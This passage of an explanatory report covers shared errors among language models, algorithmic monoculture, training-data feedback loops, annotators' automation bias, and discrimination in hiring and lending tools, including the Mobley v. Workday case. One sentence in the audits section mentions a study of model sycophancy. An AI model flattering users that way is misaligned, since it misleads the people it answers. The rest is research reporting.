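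All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Human annotators provided 5.8 effective votes on the same items. But Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the answers the models shared may sometimes have been defensible.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate the risk that all of them fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. They never all fail if the number of models that fail on a question is always even, but they can all fail on a quarter of the questions if that number is always odd. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found such a gap among 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, whereas the correlations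 between pairs predicted about 2.3%. With only 17 such failures, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

Choosing models from different families may not help much either. For two models that wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, with a correlation of ρ between their errors,

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, because they would both accept 4% even if their errors were independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the effect of pairing models from different families. They used 15 open models and simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier,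 such pairing lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, and the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate second model would probably help more than one from a different company.

### Shared data and shared foundations

Models built from the same parts do not always fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how far failures overlap by dividing the share of people whom every model fails by the share expected if the models failed independently. If two employers each reject 20% of good applicants and their errors are independent, 4% are rejected by both and the ratio is 1. If the employers share a model, both reject the same 20%, so the ratio is 0.2 / 0.04 = 5.

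In tests on credit and census records, models' failures usually overlapped more when the models had learned from the same people's records than when they were trained on separate samples, though there were exceptions. Both sets of models were almost equally accurate, so ordinary testing would have missed the difference. The overlap was also greater when measured for individuals than for racial groups. An audit that only compares groups could therefore overlook people whom every model fails.

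Bommasani and colleagues trained models to spot earrings and necklaces in celebrity portraits. Models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than those adapted from a shared foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suspect that the foundation model's much broader training made the adapted models less likely to learn quirks of the portraits. Retraining the whole foundation model led to less overlap in failures than leaving it unchanged and adding a simple classifier. In all these tests the models did different tasks, so the results do not directly show what happens when employers make the same decision with related models.

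### When a better algorithm makes hiring worse

Sharing an algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person. Each firm ranks the applicants, using either its own recruiters or an algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant still available.

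In a simplified example, one applicant is outstanding and many others are equally ordinary. Recruiters at each of two firms rank the outstanding applicant first 60% of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiters, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. Any ranking that doesn't put the outstanding applicant first puts them below second.

| | Each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant | Chance that one of the firms does |
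| --- | --- | --- |
| Both use recruiters | 42% | 84% |
| One uses the algorithm | 56% with the algorithm, 36% with recruiters | 92% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 80% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Switching raises its chance from 42% to 56% if its competitor uses recruiters, and from 36% to 40% if its competitor uses the algorithm. Both firms therefore switch, which leaves each with a 40% chance, down from 42% when both used recruiters. They do worse because the second firm now takes the next name on the same list, whereas its own recruiters would look at the applicants afresh and might find someone the first firm missed.

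Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under two fairly natural conditions, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect. Not every shared algorithm does harm, though. In the example, an algorithm that was right 90% of the time would do better than two separate teams of recruiters.

Kim and colleagues tested the trade-off in simulated job markets, using 20 language models to rate real résumés. The best applicants were least likely to find jobs when all the firms used the same randomly chosen model. They were most likely to find jobs when each firm used one of the newest models, even though those models shared more errors than randomly chosen ones. In this simulation, accuracy mattered more than variety. But the researchers used their own ratings to decide which applicants were best, and an employer might have rated them differently.

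### Who ends up without a job

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that a shared algorithm need not leave more people out of work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten miss out whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. Firms that lose their first choice to a competitor move down the list, so someone rejected by one firm may be next in line at another. Using different algorithms does not guarantee anyone a job either, since an applicant whom every algorithm ranks second can still end up unemployed if each firm has a different first choice.

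This is a good objection to the example of the ten employers. Each employer accepts everyone its model approves, so independent errors lead to more hiring and, in effect, more jobs. The example better fits decisions in which approving one person does not use up a place, such as whether online platforms ban a user.

Interviews are an intermediate case, because one applicant can have many. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same people, and three quarters of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If each firm ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get none. Some of the people without interviews may have been unsuitable for the job. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that an interview is often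 of little value to someone who doesn't get the job.

When each simulated firm could hire only one person, a shared model had some advantages for applicants. Those who found jobs got ones they liked better, since the people at the top of the shared ranking could choose among several firms. Applying to many firms also mattered less. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find a job when all firms used the same model, and about seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. A shared model could therefore help people who have little time to apply.

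A shared algorithm may still change who misses out. If every available algorithm ranked one group or another at the bottom, using a single algorithm would certainly shut out some group, whereas a mixture might not. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if no algorithm is that biased, a single one cannot shut out a whole group, but a mixture could do so by chance. They add that discrimination is easier to find and correct when all the decisions come from one ranking. This helps only if someone can access the ranking and checks it, and lawsuits over hiring software that many employers share suggest that this does not always happen in time.

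Hedden and Raghavan find another objection more convincing, that a single algorithm loses information that several different ones would provide. It may also keep choosing familiar kinds of applicant, leaving no data on how others would have performed. They answer that combining the different algorithms into one can in theory do at least as well as using them separately, but they are unsure whether this is practical. The evidence on language models suggests that the gains could be small, because models that make the same errors add little information to one another, whether firms combine them or use them separately.

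### Models that label their own training data

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied what happens when a model's outputs become training data for its successor. Suppose two thirds of the photographs of female health workers in a collection are labelled "nurse" and one third "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A classifier that picks the more common label calls all of them nurses. Some people use it to tag new photographs and post them online. When the developer adds these photographs to the training data for the next model, the share labelled "nurse" rises. If the classifier instead chose "nurse" at random two thirds of the time, the proportions would stay the same.

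Taori and Hashimoto proved that the bias does not have to keep growing. Let δ be the most that one round of training adds to the bias already in the data, m the number of new examples that people label in each round, and k the number that the model labels. Then

largest possible growth in bias = δ × (m + k) / m

Suppose the model labels 80% of the new examples and each round of training adds one percentage point of bias. The formula gives a limit of five points. At that level, the model's labels have five points of extra bias and people's labels have none, so the new data average 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. Training adds one point, so the next model is back at five. The bias stops growing because people keep labelling the other 20% of the examples.

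In the experiments, the outcome depended largely on how closely each model reproduced the proportions in its training data. In one collection of small pictures, half of which showed dogs, the share labelled "dog" grew by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds in which models labelled 80% of the new pictures. Networks that fit all their training labels can behave as though they chose labels at random in the same proportions as the training data, as Nakkiran and Bansal found with mislabelled pictures of cats. The models also became more accurate as the data grew, so a developer could have overlooked the slight increase in bias.

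Gender bias grew much more. Taori and Hashimoto used the same photographs that Zhao and colleagues had used to show that a model exaggerated the share of cooks who were women. In activities where 60% to 80% of the people were labelled female (70% on average), the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. This rose to 97% after 16 rounds, and to 95% even when people labelled half of the new photographs. In activities where most people were men, the model came to predict "male" more often.

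Feedback can also reduce a bias. In one experiment, GPT-2, a small language model, completed sentences from a collection in which 23% of the human-written endings were toxic. Only 14.5% of the first model's endings were toxic, so adding them to the training data made the data less toxic. When the models searched for the most probable wording, the share of toxic endings fell to 11.5% after 13 rounds of retraining. When they chose words partly at random, according to their probabilities, it stayed at 14.5%.

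As their text became less toxic, the models that looked for the most probable wording also became more repetitive, and the average number of quotation marks in their endings rose from 2.5 to 5.7. This increase exceeded the formula's limit when Taori and Hashimoto estimated δ from the first model's error. The formula also depends on people continuing to label as they did before, which they may not do if they use the model's answers.

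### People who pick up a model's bias

Glickman and Sharot then tested whether their network could pass its bias on to other people. The people in the earlier stage had answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and the network had raised that to 65%. Fifty new people first judged faces on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more sets of faces. After each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own.

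When the network disagreed, people changed their answer 33% of the time. The answers they gave before seeing the network's also shifted, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying individual answers. Their initial answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block, 61.4% in the last, and 56.3% over the whole session.

Another group saw answers from people instead of the network and did not become detectably more biased. People's answers were less biased than the network's, but participants' beliefs about the source also mattered. The share of "more sad" answers reached only 55.3% in the last block when the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, and rose from 49.0% to 54.6% when they presented people's answers as an AI's.

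In a task where people estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right, working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their estimates by about two points. People believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally strong relative to baseline.

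Glickman and Sharot also tested an image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed White men. They also asked people to pick which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. People chose a White man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

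The experiments were short, and how long the effects last is unknown. Glickman and Sharot also ran the feedback loop only once, since they did not train a new network on the more biased answers. Their results therefore don't show whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off, as it did in Taori and Hashimoto's calculation.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) showed that advice can reverse a stereotype as well as strengthen it. Across four experiments, 782 people looked at strangers' faces and picked traits that matched their first impressions. Without advice, they tended to pick traits associated with the stranger's gender. They then saw more faces, along with recommendations they believed came from an AI. In the first two experiments, the researchers had selected the recommendations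 in advance.

Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and recommendations that contradicted them reversed the usual pattern, though this effect was weaker. In the second experiment, the difference between the traits people chose for men and for women was 46% of the difference in the recommendations when the recommendations fitted the stereotype, and 29% when they contradicted it. People were particularly reluctant to accept stereotypically female traits for men. The results were similar when GPT-3.5 wrote descriptions built around the traits, although these descriptions were more persuasive than bare recommendations when they challenged stereotypes. All the faces were of young White adults, and the recommendations were much more one-sided than most real advice would be.

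### Annotators who check a machine's suggestions

Annotators increasingly correct a model's suggested labels instead of labelling from scratch. The resulting labels, including any model mistakes the annotators accept, then become training data. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's answer, could therefore carry errors from one model to the next.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 people. Each person checked ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. They were told that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and inserted the errors. Half of the participants only had to say whether each figure was right, while the other half also had to enter the correct value for any figure they rejected.

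The extra work made annotators accept more wrong figures but reject fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for annotators' characteristics and the time they took. The change in the kind of mistake could still matter for a model trained on the results, because a wrongly accepted figure goes straight into the data, while a wrongly rejected one may prompt a second check.

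Neither a bonus for the most accurate annotators nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a clear difference. However, people who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate than enthusiasts, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics could explain the result. All the annotators saw suggestions, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done better without them.

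The annotators rejected 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what to count. If a model made 100 digit errors and 100 rule errors, these annotators would miss about 18 digit errors and 69 rule errors, raising the share of rule errors from half to nearly 80%. Checking would leave fewer errors in total, but a larger share of them would follow a consistent pattern that the next model could learn. Adding more annotators might not help, because they may all accept the same wrong suggestion.

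## Evidence of discrimination in hiring and admissions

The best-documented case of a program copying human prejudice comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where a staff member named Franglen wrote a program, without machine learning, to decide which applicants to interview. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, a medical journal's editorial on the case, Franglen hoped to save work and make selection more consistent. Franglen analysed how the staff chose candidates and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

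The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from an applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and people from ethnic minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants, so 60 interviews would be roughly one in eight of those it gave.

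In December 1986, two senior lecturers, Burke and Collier, alerted the Commission for Racial Equality to alleged discrimination at St George's. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and a minister told Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard, 1988). The case is unusual because most claims about biased hiring software have never reached a finding.

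Franglen wrote the rules by hand, but the panel's gradings served the same purpose as labels in machine learning. According to the editorial, the program reflected bias already in the system and added none. The program was judged by how closely it agreed with the panel, so one that treated women and minorities fairly would have scored worse. Counting the students would not have exposed the bias either, because about 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at nearby Westminster Medical School.

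Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is more famous but much less well documented. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Without the model and its training labels, outsiders can't tell whether the tool copied recruiters' prejudices or picked up a pattern from the shortage of women among past applicants, which is not a labelling error.

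### Why biased managers need not produce a biased model

The saying "bias in, bias out" does not always hold, though it seems to fit both cases. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, studied managers who demand more of applicants from one group than from another. A model trained on the job performance of the people those managers hired may favour the group they discriminated against. The model favours that group more when the managers are more prejudiced, an effect Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal.

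Suppose applicants from groups A and B have identical résumés, and half of each group would do the job well. After interviews, a manager can sort each group into four equal-sized classes, whose members have a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of doing well. The manager hires anyone from A with at least a 40% chance, but requires at least a 60% chance from applicants in B. On average, 60% of those hired from A then do well, compared with 70% of those hired from B.

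The developer has the résumés, each applicant's group and the performance records, but not the manager's impressions from the interviews. The model's predictions for new applicants with this résumé depend on the label the developer chooses.

| What the model learns to predict | Whose records it learns from | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good performance | People the manager hired | 60% | 70% |
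| The manager's decision to hire | All applicants | 75% | 50% |
| Being hired and then performing well | All applicants | 45% | 35% |

With the first label, the model ranks B above A. With the second, which resembles the target Franglen used, the model copies the manager's preference and ranks B below A. The third label counts everyone the manager turned away as a failure, so the model again ranks B below A.

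The first row depends on selective labels, since the developer sees performance only for people the manager hired, much as a lender sees repayment only from borrowers it approved. Rambachan and Roth's result for this case can be written as

predicted performance = μ + average of u among people with u ≥ c + τ − μ

Here μ is the average performance of all applicants with the same résumé, u is how far above or below that average the manager expects an applicant to be, c is the usual standard for hiring, and τ is the extra amount the manager demands from the group. For B, μ is 50%, c is 40% and τ is 20 points, so the manager hires people whose u is at least 10 points. The people hired have a u of either 10 or 30, which averages 20 and gives a prediction of 70%. Raising τ never lowers this average.

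Bias reversal doesn't make the model fair. The two groups in the example are equally able, so a model with a cutoff of 65% would reject every applicant from A for no good reason. Conversely, if the manager hired everyone from B to increase the group's numbers, B's average performance would be 50%, and the model would rank B below A.

Rambachan and Roth checked the mathematics on records of police searches in New York from 2008 to 2013. They hid officers' recorded reasons for each stop from the model, to represent information that only the decision-maker has. They created datasets with different amounts of bias by treating some searches as though they had never happened. As the simulated police became more biased against Black people, a model that predicted whether a search would find contraband placed fewer Black people in the riskier half. Models that predicted whether a person would be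 searched, or would be both searched and found with contraband, placed more Black people in that half. Because the bias was artificial, the test shows that the effect can arise in realistic data, but not how often it does.

The result depends on several conditions that real hiring may not meet. The managers must know something useful that is missing from the data, and the model must be able to tell the groups apart. If its inputs only partly reveal an applicant's group, more prejudice can widen or narrow the gap between groups.

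Most importantly, the performance records must be fair. If supervisors in the example failed to recognise one in five good performers from B, the records would show 56% of B's employees performing well, compared with 60% of A's, and the reversal would disappear. Overlooking any share above one in seven would be enough to remove it. Many employers judge performance by supervisors' ratings, which can reflect the same prejudice as hiring decisions.

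### When inconsistent recruiters help

A model trained on biased decisions can be less biased than the people who made them if those people were inconsistent. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, Cowgill (2020) worked out how much inconsistency this requires and then tested a hiring model in a large company.

A hypothetical recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two applicants to interview. The applicant from an elite college has a 30% chance of passing the interview, while the one from a little-known college has a 60% chance. The recruiter prefers elite colleges but sometimes picks the other applicant, perhaps because of a good mood or a quick reading. The company records only who received an offer, and a model learns to predict offers.

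If the recruiter picks the stronger applicant 20% of the time, that type receives an offer in 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of cases and the elite type in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%. The model will then always choose the elite applicant and do worse than the recruiter, who at least made occasional exceptions. If the recruiter picks the stronger applicant 40% of the time, the figures become 24% and 18%, and the model always chooses the stronger one. In general, the model gets it right when

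q × p₁ > (1 − q) × p₀

where q is how often the recruiter picks the stronger type, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances that the stronger and weaker types pass. In this example q must exceed one third. The bigger the difference in ability, the less inconsistency the model needs.

Random errors in labels usually weaken what a model can learn, and in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces they let a slight bias grow. Here the randomness affects who gets an interview. Unlike an accidental labelling error, each unexpected interview shows how someone the recruiter would normally reject performs.

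Cowgill's argument is also a reason to distrust a model that agrees closely with past decisions. A model trained on perfectly consistent recruiters fits their decisions very well but copies their prejudice exactly, whereas one trained on erratic recruiters fits less well but can improve on their decisions. Experienced recruiters might therefore provide worse training data than novices if their judgements are more consistent and equally biased. Cowgill warns that prejudice about race or sex may be too consistent for a model to overcome.

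The company in the experiment was hiring software engineers. Its model had learned from several hundred thousand earlier applications to predict whether an application would lead to an offer, using education, work history, skills and the words in each résumé. It then scored about 40,000 new applicants and approved about 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. Half of these, chosen at random, automatically got an interview. The rest went through the usual human screening. Recruiters, interviewers and applicants did not know about the experiment.

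Human screeners interviewed about half of the applicants the model approved anyway, and the automatic interviews raised that share by another 30 percentage points. Most of the others had withdrawn. The extra interviews went to applicants the screeners would have rejected, most often for lack of qualifications. These applicants passed 37% of the time, making them 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the model and the screeners chose. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, roughly the difference between an average employee and one who outperforms 58% to 66% of colleagues.

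The model increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people without referrals or previous experience. The biggest gains came from applicants whom recruiters seldom chose but judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. The model could help a group despite marking it down. If it penalised inexperience less than the recruiters did, inexperienced applicants would benefit from the change, although its weights would appear biased against them.

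This is compatible with Rambachan and Roth's finding that labels combining a human decision with a later success pass on bias, because the two studies made different comparisons. Rambachan and Roth compared models trained on more and less biased decisions, whereas Cowgill compared one model with the recruiters it might replace. A model can inherit some of its recruiters' prejudice and still be an improvement on them. The two theories also make opposite assumptions about what recruiters know. Rambachan and Roth assume that managers notice real signs of ability that the data leave out, while Cowgill assumes that anything the data leave out is random. A company whose recruiters are good at judging applicants could therefore lose more by switching to a model than Cowgill's theory predicts.

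The experiment gives strong evidence, but only about one job at one company. The automatic group had about 400 approved applicants, and only about 120 people got interviews they would otherwise have missed. The productivity figures rest on crude measures such as lines of code. The experiment used the model only to add interviews, never to reject anyone, so it can't show whether the model would have rejected good applicants whom the recruiters would have interviewed.

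Another field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring*, found that an AI assessment of recorded interviews was substantially better than human recruiters at predicting applicants' later success in finding work. That success depends partly on other employers' decisions, so a prediction can be accurate because those employers share a prejudice.

### Audits of language models

Many newer screening tools use language models, which researchers usually audit by submitting the same résumé under different names. If the names are assigned at random and the average scores differ, the name caused the difference.

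The audits differ on who benefits. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, An and colleagues describe a large randomised experiment, published in 2025, in which leading models favoured female candidates and put Black men at a disadvantage, even when qualifications were identical. Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* reports a preference for names that sound white or male. The preference for white-sounding names is consistent with the disadvantage for Black men, but the two results conflict on sex. Differences in the models, jobs or instructions could explain this, as could developers' attempts to remove an earlier bias. A result for one model may therefore not hold for another, or for the next version of the same model.

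Combining groups can also hide a bias. Suppose a model gives white men an average score of 70, white women 74, Black men 66 and Black women 78. If each racial group has equal numbers of men and women, white and Black applicants both average 72, so an audit by race alone would miss that Black men score lowest. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, mentions related Stanford research, which found that a hiring tool could pass an audit of its overall results and still systematically screen out Black applicants.

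These experiments can show that a name changes a score, but seldom why. The preference could come from the text the model first learned from, example answers, raters' preference labels or the wording of the employer's instructions. To trace it to labels, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different labels, as Blank and colleagues did when they swapped the better and worse answers in their study of sycophancy. An auditor who can only send résumés to a finished product cannot do this. The audits are good evidence that some models discriminate, but they reveal little about whether labelling errors contribute.

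Studies suggest that human reviewers may leave much of a model's bias in place, although employers often argue that a person makes the final decision. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested human review by having 528 people screen candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI models that preferred some races. *Recruiters Follow AI’s Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) reports on two University of Washington studies of human review. Cowgill also found that screeners deferred to the model when they learned its output. A simulated bias may be stronger or more obvious than that of a real product, so 90% is not an estimate of what happens in ordinary hiring.

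### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent legal case is against Workday, whose software employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its system. A judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but allowed the case to continue on the theory of disparate impact, under which a seemingly neutral practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group much more than others. Other applicants have since joined the case.

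On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin mostly refused to dismiss the latest version of the claims against Workday. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes the order. Lin held that Workday could be directly liable under California's employment law, even for applicants outside the state, because the plaintiffs alleged that it designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. She also let one plaintiff, Jill Hughes, argue that the tools screened out people with health problems through indirect signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, which the plaintiffs had added without permission.

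At this stage a judge asks whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim. Lin did not find that the tools discriminated against anyone. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked to bring the case on behalf of much larger groups of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November. It also asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had already joined the age claim. The table lists the main disputes as reported by Dayton's BIN 1340 in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026) and Bot Mutiny in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The court has not yet made a finding of fact on any of these disputes.

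| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | What Workday argues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the tools harm some groups more? | Yes: Black applicants, women, disabled people and those over 40 | The tools assess qualifications, not protected traits |
| Did the tools affect these applicants? | Some rejections came within hours, which suggests automatic screening | No evidence that AI scored most of those who joined the age claim |
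| Who made the decisions? | Workday took part through its software | Each employer configured the tools and chose whom to reject |
| How did the tools learn? | From information about employers' existing workforces | It disputes this |

A long run of rejections is weaker evidence of discrimination than it looks, because such runs are common even without discrimination. According to testimony the plaintiffs cite, employers received 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. Workday points out that applicants reported the same mix of rejection and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison would miss a bias that changed who got rejected without changing how many did. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not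 analyse age, because the data handed over did not include it.

Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports that an outside firm's audit found no evidence of disparate impact in one of the tools, Spotlight, which grades how well an applicant matches a job. The audit covered only Workday's own vacancies in the New York area over six months, and only the five kinds of job with the most applications. It required applicants' sex and race but did not mention age or disability, so it does not address much of the lawsuit. The plaintiffs have not been able to examine Workday's internal bias tests. On 29 May a magistrate judge ruled that legal privilege protected the data, as Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

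Nothing made public so far shows which labels the tools were trained on. The June order mentions an allegation about where Workday developed the tools, and HR Dive reports that Workday did not contest that it trained them in California. In November, Workday told the court that two different companies had built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, but the published accounts do not describe those data. The product is also changing. In a release note, Workday (2026) offers customers a version of Spotlight in which a language model checks a résumé against each job requirement, but the note does not describe the model's training.

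The court could decide the case without settling this, because disparate impact concerns the results of a practice, not how a model produced them. Even proof that Workday used information about existing employees would not show which label it used. A model that learned whom employers had hired would tend to copy their preferences, while one that learned which employees performed well could favour people whom employers had held to a higher standard when hiring.

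## Evidence of harm in lending and medical care

Credit models are usually trained on repayment records rather than opinions of applicants, because lenders eventually find out who repays. If such a model rejects Black applicants more often than white ones, prejudiced labelling is a less obvious explanation than it was for the program at St George's, which copied a selection panel. Human judgement can still affect the training data, because lenders only see repayment from the people they chose to lend to. Some models are also trained on past decisions by underwriters, the staff who approve loans and set their terms.

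### Applicants without a repayment record

Repayment is a selective label because lenders observe it only for the applicants they approve. Suppose 1,000 people with short credit histories apply for a loan. Underwriters approve the 200 they trust most, and 95% of those repay. If the lender had approved the other 800, 85% of them would have repaid, so the true rate for all 1,000 is 87%. A model trained only on the approved loans will predict a 95% repayment rate for such applicants. If the developer counts every rejection as a default, the predicted rate drops to 19%, and the model will reject nearly all of them.

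The first model rates applicants too favorably because the underwriters were selective, even though every label it learned from is correct. If they were more selective with one group than another, that group could look safer, as in the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe. The second model reproduces the underwriters' caution, whatever the reason for it.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used people's repayment of other debts as a substitute for the missing outcomes. They had credit files for 50 million US consumers from 2009 to 2017. They counted a mortgage application as rejected if no new mortgage appeared within three quarters. Nearly all the rejected applicants had another debt, such as a credit card or a car loan, so the researchers could check whether those applicants fell at least 90 days behind on it within two years. Among people who got mortgages,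 trouble repaying other debts was closely linked to trouble repaying the mortgage.

Blattner and Nelson found that VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was less accurate for disadvantaged groups. They measured accuracy as the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. This chance was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. The researchers inferred ethnicity from names and addresses, so they will have put some people in the wrong group, which would tend to make a real difference look smaller.

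### How noise alone can cost people loans

A score can harm a group without being biased against it. Suppose creditworthiness has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both of two groups, and each applicant's score is their true creditworthiness plus random noise with standard deviation n. A lender's best estimate for an applicant is then

estimate = score / (1 + n²)

The noisier a credit score is, the more the lender should discount it. If the noise in group A has the same standard deviation as true creditworthiness, the lender halves each score's distance from the average. Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. If group B has 2.2 times as much noise as group A and the same spread of true creditworthiness, the lender divides that distance by nearly six, so almost everyone in B looks average.

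Suppose the lender approves anyone whose estimate is above 0.5, a standard that 31% of each group truly meets. It will approve 24% of A but only 11% of B. With a more lenient cutoff of −0.5, it would approve 76% of A and 89% of B, so the noise would help group B. Noise therefore reduces a group's approvals when its typical applicant falls short of the lender's standard.

Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit file. Training a separate model for each group or giving minority applicants more weight did little to close the accuracy gap. About half of the gap came from what the files contained, since disadvantaged applicants more often had sparse histories, past defaults or only one type of loan. The rest was mostly among people with no recorded default. Some of their missed payments may have gone unreported, which would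 be a labelling error, but their finances may also have been harder to predict.

To estimate the effect of better information, the researchers built a model of a mortgage lender. They needed to know the risk of lending to applicants who barely qualified. US banks lend more freely shortly before regulators examine how well they serve local communities, so the extra borrowers at those times are borderline cases. The more their default rate exceeds the average borrower's, the better the lender's information is at separating safe applicants from risky ones, and if the two rates are about equal, the information is nearly useless.

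In this model, making scores equally precise for everyone would remove up to half of the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of the increase in approvals for minority applicants would come from fewer rejections of people who made economic sense to lend to. The difference in accuracy was measured using real applicants' records, but the effect on approvals is simulated.

All of this can happen without a prejudiced labeller, though past discrimination could contribute. A person who cannot get credit has less chance to build a credit record, so their next score is less reliable too. Blattner and Nelson call this persistence "credit score hysteresis".

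### Whether algorithms narrow the gap

Another way to look for harm is to compare what similar borrowers pay. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, take on the risk of default for many US mortgages and set their own price for it. If that price is the same for two borrowers, the risk of default does not justify a lender charging one of them more. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019) uses such comparisons to estimate discrimination.

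In the abstract of a 2019 draft, Bartlett and colleagues reported that lenders charged Latino and Black borrowers 0.079 percentage points more interest on home-purchase mortgages and 0.036 points more on refinancing. On a $200,000 loan, that is about $158 a year for a purchase and $72 for refinancing. They also estimated that lenders rejected between 0.74 and 1.3 million minority applications because of discrimination from 2009 to 2015. Fintech lenders, which rely on algorithms instead of face-to-face meetings, did not discriminate in approvals and discriminated less on price.

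The published version is less favourable to algorithms. Bartlett and colleagues reported in 2022 that fintech lenders' price gaps were similar to those of other lenders on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The fintech gaps were smaller on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration: those issued from 2009 to 2015, and refinancing loans in 2018 and 2019. They estimated that the gaps across all lenders cost minority borrowers over $450 million a year.

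These harms occurred in real loans, but the study compared lenders rather than training data, so it cannot link the harms to labels. Software could charge some borrowers more because they are unlikely to shop around, even if every label used to train it were correct. The finding about approvals is also old, and algorithmic lending has since become common. According to NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, 45% of the largest US mortgage lenders already offered online or app-based loans by the time of the draft.

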